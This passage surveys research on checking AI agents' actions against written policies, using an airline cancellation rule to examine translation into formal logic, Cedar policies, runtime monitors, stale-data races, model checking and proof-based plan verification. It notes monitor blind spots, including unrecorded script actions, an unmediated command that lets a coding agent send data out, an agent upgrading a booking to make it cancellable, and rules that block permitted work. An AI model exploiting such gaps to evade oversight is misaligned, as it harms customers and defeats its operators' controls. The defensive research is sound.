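$$\forall c:\text{Cancel-Resv}.\;\exists c':\text{No-Flown}.\;\; c' \prec c \,\land\, c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

This formula passes the solver's check because it allows some cancellations and forbids others. Translated back into English, it might read, "Before cancelling a reservation, the agent must have checked that no flight has been flown," which sounds right.

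For the first test, someone at the airline labels five traces, all for bookings less than 24 hours old.

| Trace | Airline's label | Flawed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Check RES123 (true), cancel RES123 | allowed | accepts |
| Cancel RES123 without a check | forbidden | rejects |
| Check RES123 (false), cancel RES123 | forbidden | rejects |
| Answer a question about baggage | allowed | accepts |
| Check RES123 (true), cancel RES456 | forbidden | accepts |

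Only the last trace exposes the error. A tester who considered one reservation at a time would have stopped at the fourth trace and approved the rule.

In the second test, another translator formalizes the same sentence independently, and a solver compares the results. Both translators have to use the same predicates, or the solver can't tell what corresponds to what. Two reservations are enough to show the difference, so both rules can go into LTL. If the second translator gets the rule right, the two versions are

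$$\text{correct: } \big((\neg\text{cancel}_1)\,\mathsf{W}\,\text{clear}_1\big) \land \big((\neg\text{cancel}_2)\,\mathsf{W}\,\text{clear}_2\big)$$

$$\text{flawed: } (\neg\text{cancel}_1 \land \neg\text{cancel}_2)\;\mathsf{W}\;(\text{clear}_1 \lor \text{clear}_2)$$

The solver looks for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. It finds one in which the agent checks reservation 1 and cancels reservation 2, which only the flawed rule accepts. It finds no trace that only the correct rule accepts, so the flawed rule can cause false passes but not false blocks. The solver can't determine which translator was right, but anyone at the airline can judge from this one trace, which nobody had to think of beforehand. If both translators had left out the reservation number, the solver would have proved the two wrong rules equivalent.

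### Asking about what the text leaves out

Some gaps are in the policy itself, and then someone has to ask. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe a system that settles the meaning of an access policy in small pieces before it writes the policy in Cedar. Their example is a musician who shares an album. Members of her band and her producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The system works as follows:

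1. A language model proposes the vocabulary, and a reviewer approves it. If the vocabulary treats "band member" as a kind of user, members of any band can download the album, and no later check will notice.
2. The model notes which requests each sentence governs. If the text doesn't say whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks the reviewer.
3. The model writes each condition as a short Cedar rule. Cedar's solver checks that the rule allows some requests but not all, and the reviewer compares it, in plain English, with its source sentence.
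4. A program combines the approved conditions into a set $L$ of requests that the policy must allow and a set $U$ of requests that it may allow.
5. The model writes the policy, and the solver checks that the permitted requests lie between the two sets, $L \subseteq \text{permitted} \subseteq U$. If they don't, the model receives a request on which the policy fails and tries again.

Step 2 would have helped the programmer who mistook the 24-hour rule for the airline's whole policy. Asking "Are these the only grounds on which the agent may cancel?" would have led the programmer to consider business-class tickets and flights that the airline has cancelled.

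Vatsa and colleagues tested the system on 200 cases with known correct policies. Using GPT-6-Luna, it produced a policy equivalent to the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. It finished 197 cases, and all of those policies passed the checks in step 5. Nineteen of them were wrong but passed because the approved target was also wrong. In 17 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow requests it should have denied, so most of the errors were false passes. Language models did the reviewing, and nobody has yet measured how well the system works with human reviewers. The English in these cases was also more explicit than most real policies, because a language model wrote it from structured specifications.

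The researchers derived 316 requests from three older sets of real requirements, which were a harder test of the vocabulary. The system's vocabulary could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. The model working directly could express 253 and decided 109 correctly.

### Statistical acceptance

Another approach is to accept a translation only when the translator's past record justifies it. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes an LTL translator that guarantees a chosen success rate and asks the user for help when it is unsure. The guarantee comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction, which in its basic form has three steps:

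1. Collect $n$ English rules with known correct formulas. For each, record a score for how unlikely the translator found the correct formula.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and set the threshold $q$ at the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. With 99 rules and an error rate of 5%, this is the 95th.
3. For a new rule, keep every candidate formula that scores no more than $q$. If one remains, accept it. If several remain, ask the user to choose.

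The correct formula is then among the remaining candidates with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds only if the new rule is exchangeable with the earlier ones, roughly meaning that it could have been drawn at random from the same source. *ConformalNL2LTL* states that the guarantee may fail for unfamiliar kinds of instruction, although the translator still did satisfactorily on some of them with little help. Its tests used GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 on instructions for robots.

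An airline couldn't carry such a guarantee over from robot commands. It would need a large collection of policy clauses with human-verified formulas, which few companies are likely to have. Even then, the guarantee would cover only average accuracy across rules. If permissions made up 5% of the collection, a translator that got every permission wrong could still meet a 95% target. This is a real concern because Newcomb and Ochoa found that errors were concentrated in permissions.

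### What a high block rate means

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, combined several of these checks in one automatic pipeline and applied it to MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in which an agent looks up medical records and places orders. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had used GPT-5.2 and an automated hazard analysis to create one with 88 rules. They considered 57 rules to be within scope and 34 to be enforceable by ordinary program code. They hand-coded 23 of those 34. Of the other eleven, the benchmark already enforced one, and ten required medical expertise.

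Mondl and colleagues gave the same 88 rules to Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote them in Cedar. Cedar's own tools checked the result for syntax errors, vacuous rules and conflicts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether it matched the policy. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further rules from Hong and colleagues' program code. They then replayed recorded runs and counted those in which Cedar would have refused at least one action. On the ordinary tasks, Cedar blocked nearly every run in which the agent tried to write to a medical record:

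| Agent's tools | Runs with an attempted write | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| A separate tool for each function | 84 | 79 (94.0%) |
| Separate tools with the hand-coded rules | 86 | 85 (98.8%) |

Mondl and colleagues attribute their high block rates to broader coverage of the policy. But a single rule that forbade all writing would score 100%. Let $u$ be the share of runs that violate the written policy, $d$ the share of those that the system blocks, and $f$ the share of compliant runs that it blocks. The block rate is

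$$b = u\,d + (1-u)\,f$$

We can't determine from the block rate alone how many runs violated the policy, how many of those Cedar caught, or how many compliant runs it blocked. In the last row of the table, Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 runs. All 85 might have violated the policy, or only 20 might have, with Cedar catching those and also blocking 65 of the 66 compliant runs.

The published rules contain signs of both. The two that fired most often, 416 times each, refuse any write until the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it. The policy does require this, so many of these refusals may be correct, unless the program that searches the conversation for a confirmation missed some. Other rules are stricter than the policy:

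- The policy tells the agent to ask whether a duplicate entry is intended. The Cedar rule forbids duplicates outright, and it fired 89 times.
- The policy allows the agent to retry a failed write once it has confirmed that the first attempt had no effect. The Cedar rule forbids every such retry, and it fired 173 times.
- The policy says to retrieve only what is needed. The Cedar rule turns this into a limit of 50 records per query, a number that appears nowhere in the policy, and it fired 139 times.
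- A rule copied from the program code refuses any order for a medical service whose stated priority isn't "stat", meaning immediate, and it fired 280 times. The policy has no such requirement, and it forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user has said so.

None of these rules is vacuous or contradictory. In the first two cases, the rule omits the exception because, according to comments in the code, the recorded runs contain no confirmation of the kind the exception needs.

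Cedar also blocked runs in which the agent only read records. With the hand-coded rules in place, it blocked 167 of the 300 ordinary runs. In 82 of those, the agent didn't attempt a write, although the paper states that Cedar can't block such runs. Hong and colleagues report that the agent completed 67% of the tasks in this condition. If the two papers used the same runs, as the matching conditions suggest, Cedar blocked at least 67 runs in which the agent completed its task. Some of these may have been unsafe successes, in which the agent got the right result without asking for confirmation, and others may have been false blocks.

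To separate the two, someone with medical knowledge would read the policy and each run, without seeing Cedar's verdict, and label every proposed action as allowed or forbidden. The false-block rate would be the share of allowed actions that Cedar refused, and the false-pass rate would be the share of forbidden actions that it accepted. In some runs, the agent would have to do everything the policy requires before writing, because otherwise there would be no allowed writes for Cedar to refuse wrongly. Measuring utility would also require running the agent again with Cedar switched on and counting how many tasks the agent still completes. Mondl and colleagues did not do this rerun, though they warn that developers tend to disable protections that interfere too often.

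The hand-coded rules need the same labels. Hong and colleagues report no violations once their rules were in force, but they counted violations with those same rules, so the count had to be zero even if one of the rules was wrong.

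## Connecting the rule to tools and data

A formula can match the airline's intention exactly and still give the wrong verdict, because a program has to work out from real data whether each predicate is true. If the flown-status tool returns "true" for a passenger who is already in the air, $\text{clear}_r$ becomes true and the agent may cancel. Comparing the formula with the policy would not reveal this error, since the formula is right.

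### From a phrase to a return value

The simplified airline rule tests one result of a tool that takes a reservation number. In the full list of formulas that He and colleagues used, the tool takes a list of flights instead, so "no flight flown" needs two earlier calls, a lookup $g$ and a check $d$:

$$\forall c:\text{Cancel}.\;\exists g:\text{Lookup}.\;\exists d:\text{No-Flown}.\;\; g \prec c \land d \prec c \land g.\text{rid}=c.\text{rid} \land d.\text{flights}=g.\text{flights} \land d.\text{result}=\text{true}$$

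The condition $d.\text{flights}=g.\text{flights}$ requires the agent to check the flights that the lookup returned. Without it, the agent could check next month's flights, get "true" and cancel a trip that is half over.

Other predicates are simple tests on text, which are easy to get wrong. For tasks involving databases, He and colleagues require any query containing "DELETE" to also contain "WHERE", so that it names the rows to delete. A query ending in "WHERE 1=1" passes this test but deletes every row in the table. Another formula forbids terminal commands that contain both "rm", the command for deleting files, and an extension such as ".csv". Taken literally, it also forbids running a script called format.py on sales.csv, because "format" contains "rm".

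### Predicates that no tool reports

Some predicates, such as whether an insured passenger has a weather reason for cancelling, depend on judgement. The planning language by He and colleagues lets a language model supply such a value, which a program then checks against a condition. In their example, the model chooses flights with enough seats in the requested cabin, and the program checks that it chose at least one flight and that each has a seat for every passenger. If the answer fails, the model can retry a limited number of times before the run stops. The check rejects full flights but doesn't require the flights to come from the search results, so an invented flight with enough seats would pass.

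Agents that operate a screen rely on perception to evaluate almost every predicate. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) explains that such an agent checks predicates by having a vision model read a screenshot. If the airline's software shows departures in a table, the agent can misjudge a passenger's status by reading the wrong row.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, give some idea of how often a model mislabels. They asked GPT-4o to label a pair of tools as risky if the data the first tool reads could change before the second acts on it. A monitor using these labels caught 25% of the risky sequences in a benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in an agent's plans. GPT-4o is now old, and it saw only descriptions of the tools, whereas the researchers who set the reference labels also considered the user's request and the plan. The result is therefore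 better evidence about labelling without context than about current models. Even a modest error rate per label matters more in a long plan, which needs more labels.

### Tool contracts

A tool contract has a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. For Cancel-Resv, the precondition might be that the reservation number exists, and the postcondition that the returned reservation has the status "cancelled". Anyone checking a plan before it runs must assume that the postconditions will hold. If the plan cancels a reservation and then refunds it, they must assume that the cancellation will work.

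If a tool returns a result that breaks its postcondition, He and colleagues' system aborts the run, because the earlier check of the plan relied on a false assumption. Aborting doesn't undo what the tool has already done. After an ordinary failure such as a network timeout, the agent receives the error and may try again. Retrying can also be dangerous: if the tool finished its work before the connection failed, a second attempt could pay a refund twice. A precondition that the refund has not already been paid would prevent this.

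A postcondition can hold even when the predicate's value is wrong. If the contract for No-Flown requires only that the result be "true" or "false", a wrong "true" satisfies it. A stronger contract could require the result to agree with the departure records, but the checker would need access to those records.

### Where an argument came from

An invented reservation number or refund can look just like a real one. To tell them apart, a system can record a value's provenance, meaning which earlier results it came from. He and colleagues write this dependence as $\rightsquigarrow$ and use it in a rule for refunds:

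$$\forall c:\text{Refund}.\;\exists c':\text{Get-Resv}.\;\; c'.\text{result} \rightsquigarrow c.\text{amount} \,\land\, c.\text{rid} = c'.\text{rid}$$

When their verifier examines a plan, it keeps a set of tags for each variable:

1. A variable that receives a tool's result gets that tool's tag.
2. A variable computed from other variables gets all of their tags.
3. A variable set to a constant gets none.

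Suppose a plan looks up RES123 and sets the refund to the booking's price minus a $20 fee. The refund carries the tag "Get-Resv", so the verifier accepts it. If the plan instead sets the refund directly to $400, the refund has no tag and the verifier rejects the plan, even if $400 is the correct amount.

The provenance tags identify the tool but not the particular call, so an agent that looks up two reservations could refund the first at the price of the second. The tags also can't show that a calculation is right, because ten times the price carries the same tag as the price.

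The airline formulas test reservation numbers more simply, by requiring the number passed to the cancellation tool to match an earlier lookup. This catches a number that the agent never looked up, but it doesn't show that the booking belongs to the customer. An agent that misreads RES123 as RES132 could look up RES132, run every check on it and cancel a stranger's trip. He and colleagues' formulas for the shop require an order number to appear in the customer's own list of orders, but their formulas for cancelling flights have no equivalent check.

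### Grounding a rule in the trace

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe a runtime monitor that takes its predicates from the trace. It enforces the written rules that come with "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. It works in three steps:

1. A program turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a limited record of the output. Reading a file becomes the same kind of event whether the agent used a file tool or typed a command.
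2. Claude Opus 4.6 translates the skill's rules into a policy language, using the actions, argument names and values found in the trace. Another program rejects statements that don't fit this vocabulary.
3. A solver tests each rule against the events. If a pending call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and identifies the call responsible.

A rule can require two events to share a value, as the airline rule does with reservation numbers. In Li and colleagues' main example, an agent processing dashcam video must validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it to find moving objects. In one run, the agent validated only the final output. VIGIL detected the violation because its rule required the agent to validate the same estimate that the next step used.

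Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained violations. The table also gives results for VIGIL without argument data, where rules could refer to an action but not to the file or value involved, and for Claude Opus 4.6 judging each run directly.

| Checker | Violations caught | False alarms on the other 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 95.8% (69) | 10.0% (8) |
| VIGIL without argument data | 63.9% | 16.2% |
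| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 66.7% (48) | 6.3% (5) |

Without the arguments, VIGIL caught slightly fewer violations than the judge and raised more false alarms. Much of its advantage therefore came from better predicates. Some of its remaining false alarms came from translation errors. One rule applied only to bulk calendar changes, but the formal version omitted "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

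The test probably makes VIGIL look more accurate than it would be in use. Li and colleagues counted a run as a violation only if they could identify the responsible events in the trace, and they discarded runs that lacked the evidence to judge. In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them as violations.

VIGIL prompts the model to mark a rule "Unsupported" when the available vocabulary can't express it. The airline's exception for bad weather might be such a rule. A translator that guessed instead might test whether the passenger's reason contains the word "weather". That test would accept "nothing to do with the weather, I changed my mind" and reject "there's a hurricane". The test would also look like any other working rule, so nobody would know to review it.

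Marking the rule as unsupported is better because the airline then knows that something is missing. But an unsupported rule doesn't block anything, so the airline should send the cancellations covered by the rule to a person. Dropping the exception instead, as in Mondl and colleagues' medical rules, would make the rule too strict.

VIGIL's reliance on the trace can also cause an error when the agent never calls No-Flown. That action is then absent from the trace, so the model might mark the rule unsupported even though the agent has broken it. Li and colleagues define a term with no counterpart in the trace as matching nothing, so the verdict is still correct if the model writes the rule anyway. Taking the vocabulary from the tool definitions as well as the trace would make the mistake less likely.

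### Gaps in what the checker can see

A missing event type can cause a false pass or a false block. VIGIL treats anything absent from the trace as not having happened, so it passes forbidden actions that aren't recorded. In one violation it missed, a script archived a file and deleted the original without the required integrity check. The archiving and deletion happened inside the script, so neither appeared in the trace. The same assumption causes a false block when a required check is done but not recorded, for example if a member of staff confirms by phone that the passenger hasn't flown.

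Sometimes the event is present but mislabeled. If a judge labels a passenger's dislike of rain as a weather emergency, a correctly evaluated formula will allow a cancellation because the predicate is wrongly set to true.

A description of the state can also be too coarse to separate safe cases from unsafe ones. An example is the agent that upgraded a booking to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround the policy doesn't permit. The eligibility formula from He and colleagues reads the cabin from a lookup. If the agent looked up the booking again after the upgrade, the cabin would be "business" and the formula would accept the cancellation. To distinguish this booking from one that was originally in business, the formula would need the original cabin or a record of the upgrade. Similarly, the policy sets $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the compensation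 formulas accept either amount in either case.

An agent may also cause the same effect through a tool that the rule doesn't mention. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on a coding agent. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but one command that could also send data out ran without approval. The paper recommends complete mediation, which means every request for a protected resource must pass through the monitor. For the airline, this would mean checking every change to the reservation database, whichever tool makes it.

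### Data that changes after the check

Even a correct answer can go out of date. The formula $(\neg\text{cancel}_r)\,\mathsf{W}\,\text{clear}_r$ sets no limit on the age of the check, so a check made at the start of a long conversation still counts after the passenger has boarded. Likewise, an agent could find that a booking is 23 hours and 55 minutes old and cancel it ten minutes later. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It has a long history in operating systems, but there is little research on it in agents, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on it.

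In the first of these papers, Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and found that 56 involved reading something and later relying on it. Merging risky pairs of tools into single operations cut the average gap between the two steps from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks. With two other defences added, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs.

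A database can close the gap by testing the conditions in the same operation that makes the change. For the airline, the command might be:

```
UPDATE reservations SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 'RES123' AND status <> 'cancelled'
  AND flown = false
  AND now() - booked_at <= interval '24 hours';
```

If any condition is false when the command runs, the database changes nothing. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with two simpler guards on 16 kinds of operation in the PostgreSQL database. The airline examples below assume that boarding updates the reservation's record. The last column gives the share of 1,600 harmless changes that made each guard block a write.

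| The guard blocks the write if | Customer adds a meal request | Someone logs an unrelated note | Passenger boards | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | blocks | blocks | blocks | 100% |
| this record has changed | blocks | allows | blocks | 80% |
| a safety condition is now false | allows | allows | blocks | 0% |

None of the three allowed an unsafe write in 3,520 scripted trials. A separate check followed by an ordinary write allowed an unsafe write in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing without any check. The researchers timed the changes to fall between the check and the write, so this percentage doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

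The third guard was safe only for the conditions someone had declared. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside those conditions, and all five got past it. This could happen at the airline if another company's system kept the flown status, because the reservation database couldn't check it in the same operation.

The second guard compares the record's current version number with the one the agent read, so its reliability depends on where that earlier number came from. No unsafe write got through when the software recorded the number, but 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when small language models supplied it. In 43.7% of its proposals, one of these models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had just seen. If the agent reads version 17 but reports 18, and the passenger's boarding then changes the record to version 18, the guard finds a match and allows the cancellation.

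An agent using someone else's website usually can't combine the check and the action into one step. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed while the agents were deciding what to do. In one test, the agent was to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked. All ten agents failed this test and every other test in which data changed or a code expired. Three resisted layout changes because they selected buttons by their identity in the page's code rather than their position on the screen.

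Jiang and colleagues then gave one agent a program that watched the page and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed. In 14 test cases, each run ten times, the agent no longer acted on an outdated page, whereas a warning in its prompt had made no measurable difference. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning before. The program can also stop the agent for harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, so it would block some safe actions on a busy page.

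## Checking a plan before it runs

A plan that cancels a reservation without checking whether a passenger has boarded is wrong whatever the data turn out to be, so a program can reject it before the agent calls any tools. Checking the plan in advance cannot rule out that a passenger will board just after the agent checks. Early rejection also avoids half-finished work. If an agent books a replacement flight and only then finds that it may not cancel the old one, the customer is left with two bookings.

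### Model checking

Model checking is an exhaustive search of a plan's possible runs for one that breaks a rule. Suppose the plan for cancelling reservation $r$ has a mistake in one branch. The agent looks up the booking, checks the flown status if the passenger is in economy, and cancels straight away if the passenger is in business class. The simplified airline rule makes no exception for business class, but a tester who tried only economy bookings would see nothing wrong. A model checker finds the mistake in five steps:

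1. It represents the plan as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow to every step that could come next. The answer to the flown-status check isn't known yet, so the graph has one node for "true" and another for "false".
2. It negates the rule, which gives a description of the runs to look for. The negation of $(\neg\text{cancel}_r)\,\mathsf{W}\,\text{clear}_r$ is $(\neg\text{clear}_r)\,\mathsf{U}\,(\text{cancel}_r \land \neg\text{clear}_r)$, meaning that the agent cancels $r$ and no check has cleared it by then.
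3. It turns the negated rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run one step at a time and stores only what matters to the rule. This one starts in the state "unchecked". A successful check moves it to "cleared", where it stays, and a cancellation while it is still "unchecked" moves it to "violated".
4. It combines the two by pairing each plan step $v$ with each automaton state $q$. If $\delta(q,v)$ is the automaton's state after step $v$, every arrow $v \to v'$ in the plan becomes an arrow $(v,q) \to (v',\delta(q,v))$ between pairs.
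5. It searches the pairs from the start. If the automaton reaches "violated", the path that led there is a counterexample.

For this plan, the search covers six pairs:

| Plan step | Automaton before | Automaton after |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the booking | unchecked | unchecked |
| Cancel (business class) | unchecked | **violated** |
| Check returns "true" | unchecked | cleared |
| Check returns "false" | unchecked | unchecked |
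| Cancel (after the check) | cleared | cleared |
| Refuse | unchecked | unchecked |

Cancelling appears twice because its safety depends on what came before it. The counterexample is "look up a business-class booking, then cancel it", so a developer or a language model repairing the plan can find exactly where the problem is. If the search had covered every reachable pair without finding a violation, it would have proved that no run of the graph breaks the rule. When a rule requires a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, the search looks for a run that ends with that action still undone.

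### Workflows laid out in advance

Several frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and Google's ADK, make the developer lay out the possible steps as a graph, and the language model only chooses among them while the agent runs. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads this graph directly from the framework, so nobody has to write a separate model of the agent. The program uses the search above to check rules about the order of steps, and runs six simpler checks on the graph's structure. One looks for dead ends. Another can test whether every route to a sensitive tool requires human approval, by deleting all the human-approval steps and seeing whether the tool is still reachable.

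Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows of their own, in which they had deliberately put typical faults. Five had structural faults, such as an email agent that drafted a reply but had no route to sending it, and ten had no human-approval step. These results show that the tool can find such faults, but they don't measure how common the faults are. The search also found a missing review step that ten random simulated runs of the same workflow had not reached. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps.

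The graph contains every route the developer drew, including some that the agent's routing conditions may make impossible, so the tool can raise false alarms. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many. The tool can also wrongly pass a plan, because it recognises human approval in LangGraph by the word "human" in a step's name. It could mistake a step called "humanize_text" for human approval, and it would treat one called "manager_review" as an ordinary model call.

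One of the paper's 15 rules shows that a sound search can still accept an unsafe plan if the rule it checks is badly specified. The rule is meant to require approval for software deployments, but it reads $\text{deploy} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{approve}$. A workflow that deploys first and asks for approval afterwards satisfies it, just as an airline agent could check after cancelling. The automaton the paper defines for such rules reports a violation only if the agent deploys again before the first deployment is approved, so a single deployment that nobody ever approves would also pass.

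### When a language model writes the graph

Most plans don't come with a graph. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had a language model write one from a plan in English, together with an LTL formula, and passed both to a model checker called NuSMV. The model wrote the graph in four steps:

1. It turned each fact about the situation into a true-or-false variable.
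2. It set the variables to their starting values.
3. It wrote each action as a change to the variables, allowed only if the action's preconditions held.
4. It added a "stage" variable so that the actions happened in the plan's order.

NuSMV can search such a graph by a method called bounded model checking, which turns the question into a logic puzzle. For runs of $k$ steps and a property $\varphi$, the puzzle is

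$$\psi_k = \text{Init}(s_0) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}\text{Trans}(s_i,s_{i+1}) \;\land\; \neg\varphi(s_0,\ldots,s_k)$$

A solution is a counterexample, a list of states that starts in a valid initial state, follows only allowed steps and breaks the property. If no solution exists, no run of $k$ steps breaks the property, but a longer run might.

Ramani and colleagues tested this on PlanBench, a set of planning problems, where the task was to judge whether a plan was valid. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted plans that were valid (precision) with the share of valid plans that were accepted (recall). They also had each language model classify the plans without a model checker.

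| Model and method | F1 | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 96.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 alone | 99.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 51.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 80.0% | 0% |

Both models did better alone than with NuSMV. The F1 scores also leave out plans that NuSMV could not check, usually because the model's output contained a syntax error. If those plans count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV falls from 95.9% to about 89%. Most of its other errors were rejections of valid plans. It rejected nearly 7% of the valid plans, and fewer than 1% of the plans it accepted were invalid.

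The formula in these tests was always $\mathsf{F}(\text{goal})$, which means that the plan eventually reaches its goal. An agent that cancels a reservation after the flight has been flown can still satisfy this formula, so the experiment provides little evidence about rules on what an agent must not do. It also didn't measure whether the graphs matched the plans. Ramani and colleagues noticed that some of GPT-5's graphs passed even though they didn't fully reflect the plan.

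The plans were also fixed lists of actions, without the branches that an airline plan needs. According to He and colleagues, the plans in *VeriPlan* (2025), a planning tool for ordinary users that includes a model checker, are also fixed lists.

### Proving an airline plan safe

He and colleagues' system, Soteria, has the language model write its plan in a small formal language from the start, so nobody needs to translate it. A plan is a set of states joined by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action and can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may take it. Their example is a faulty plan for cancelling a reservation, simplified here to the 24-hour ground:

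| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | resv = Get-Resv(rid) | Check age |
| Check age | hrs = Hours-Diff(booking time, now) | Check rules |
| Check rules | none | Cancel if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel-Resv(rid, reason) | Done |

A model checker that listed states one at a time would need a separate state for every possible number of hours. Soteria instead uses deductive checking, which describes all the possibilities at a state with one formula, $\Sigma(s)$, and reasons from that. To get the formula for the next state, it takes what was true before, adds the guard $g$ and adds whatever the action guarantees:

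$$\Sigma(s') = \delta\big(\Sigma(s) \land g\big)$$

Here $\delta$ adds the tool's postcondition, or the new value if the action sets a variable. At "Check rules", the formula contains the guarantees of Get-Resv and Hours-Diff. At "Cancel", it also contains $\text{hrs} \le 24$, because the agent reaches that step only when this condition holds. Where two branches meet, the formula requires only that the facts from at least one branch be true.

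Soteria then generates conditions of three kinds and passes them to Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover.

- **Tool contracts.** The known facts must imply the precondition of every tool the plan calls, $\Sigma(s) \land g \Rightarrow P_a(\vec{v})$, where $P_a$ is the precondition of tool $a$ and $\vec{v}$ its arguments.
- **Progress.** Every state before the end must be reachable, and at least one of its guards must be true, $\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \lor \cdots \lor g_n$. If the guards at "Check rules" were "under 24 hours" and "over 24 hours", the plan would get stuck at exactly 24.
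- **Policy.** Every path to an end state must satisfy every policy rule. To prove this, Soteria keeps a log for each relevant tool, with the step number, arguments and result of each call. The log exists only in the proof, because no tool has run yet.

The faulty plan passes the progress check, since one of its two guards is always true. It fails on policy. Over the logs $L$, the rule on flown flights becomes

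$$\forall i < |L_{\text{Cancel}}|.\;\exists j < |L_{\text{No-Flown}}|.\;\; \text{step}_j < \text{step}_i \,\land\, \text{rid}_j = \text{rid}_i \,\land\, \text{result}_j = \text{true}$$

On the path that ends in "Done", the cancellation log has one entry and the No-Flown log has none. The rule requires a No-Flown entry here, so it is false, and Dafny reports an error. Soteria then rejects the plan and reports which rule failed. The path that ends in "Not permitted" passes because nothing has been cancelled on it.

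To repair the plan, the planner has to add both a call to No-Flown and a guard that lets the agent go on to cancel only if the call returns "true". Without the guard, Dafny still couldn't prove that the result was "true", because the tool's contract also allows "false". Once the guard is in place, the proof covers every reservation and every result the tools' contracts allow.

Such plans are hard for a language model to write, so He and colleagues gave it verified sub-plans for standard procedures. A plan for "cancel my reservation and refund me" can call the cancellation sub-plan as if it were a tool, and Dafny then checks only that the sub-plan's contract fits the plan that calls it. In a test on airline conversations, GPT-5.4-mini was allowed eight retries per plan, and 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. On the first attempt, 48.5% passed with sub-plans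 and 23.3% without.

### Policy code with a proof

A developer can also apply the proof to the code that will judge the agent's actions, and leave the plan alone. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system from Google that works this way:

1. From a safety request in English, a language model writes a policy function in Python and a list of constraints on it.
2. A model lists ambiguities in the request. The user settles them, or another model picks the most plausible reading.
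3. A model writes ordinary software tests, and the system revises the function until it passes or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. A program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints, again with a limit on attempts.
5. When the agent proposes an action, a language model reads the relevant values from the agent's data and passes them to the function.

The proof in step 4 has the form of a Hoare triple, $\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\,p\,\{C_{\text{post}}\}$, which means that if the precondition is true when program $p$ starts, the postcondition is true when it ends. For the airline it might be

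$$\{\text{hours} \ge 0\}\;\;\text{mayCancel}(\text{unflown}, \text{hours})\;\;\{\text{result} \rightarrow (\text{unflown} \land \text{hours} \le 24)\}$$

A function that refused every cancellation would also satisfy this, although ordinary tests would expose it. Step 5 is the weaker point, because the verified function can't correct the error if the model misreads the conversation and wrongly sets "unflown" to true.

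On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard reduced the attackers' success rate to 0% with all four models that Miculicich and colleagues tried. A plain guardrail, in which a language model judged each action against the policy, also achieved 0%, but agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, they completed 63.3% under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the guardrail.

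The proof probably does not explain this advantage. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success fell to 0% before they added the proof step. When VeriGuard simply blocked each offending action, agents completed only 38.1% of tasks, slightly fewer than with the plain guardrail. The best result came from combining a narrower block with a request for a new plan, so much of the gain may come from how the system responds to a violation. Miculicich and colleagues also warn that the proof is only as good as the constraints, which a language model wrote and a user still has to check.

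### Models that check their own actions

Formal checking may still be necessary even if a language model can judge actions directly. In *VerAct*, Nguyen found that having models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%, mainly through confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic mistakes (33.5%). An airline agent could make both mistakes if a customer books at 23:50 on Monday and asks to cancel at 00:10 on Wednesday, 20 minutes after a 24-hour cancellation window closes.

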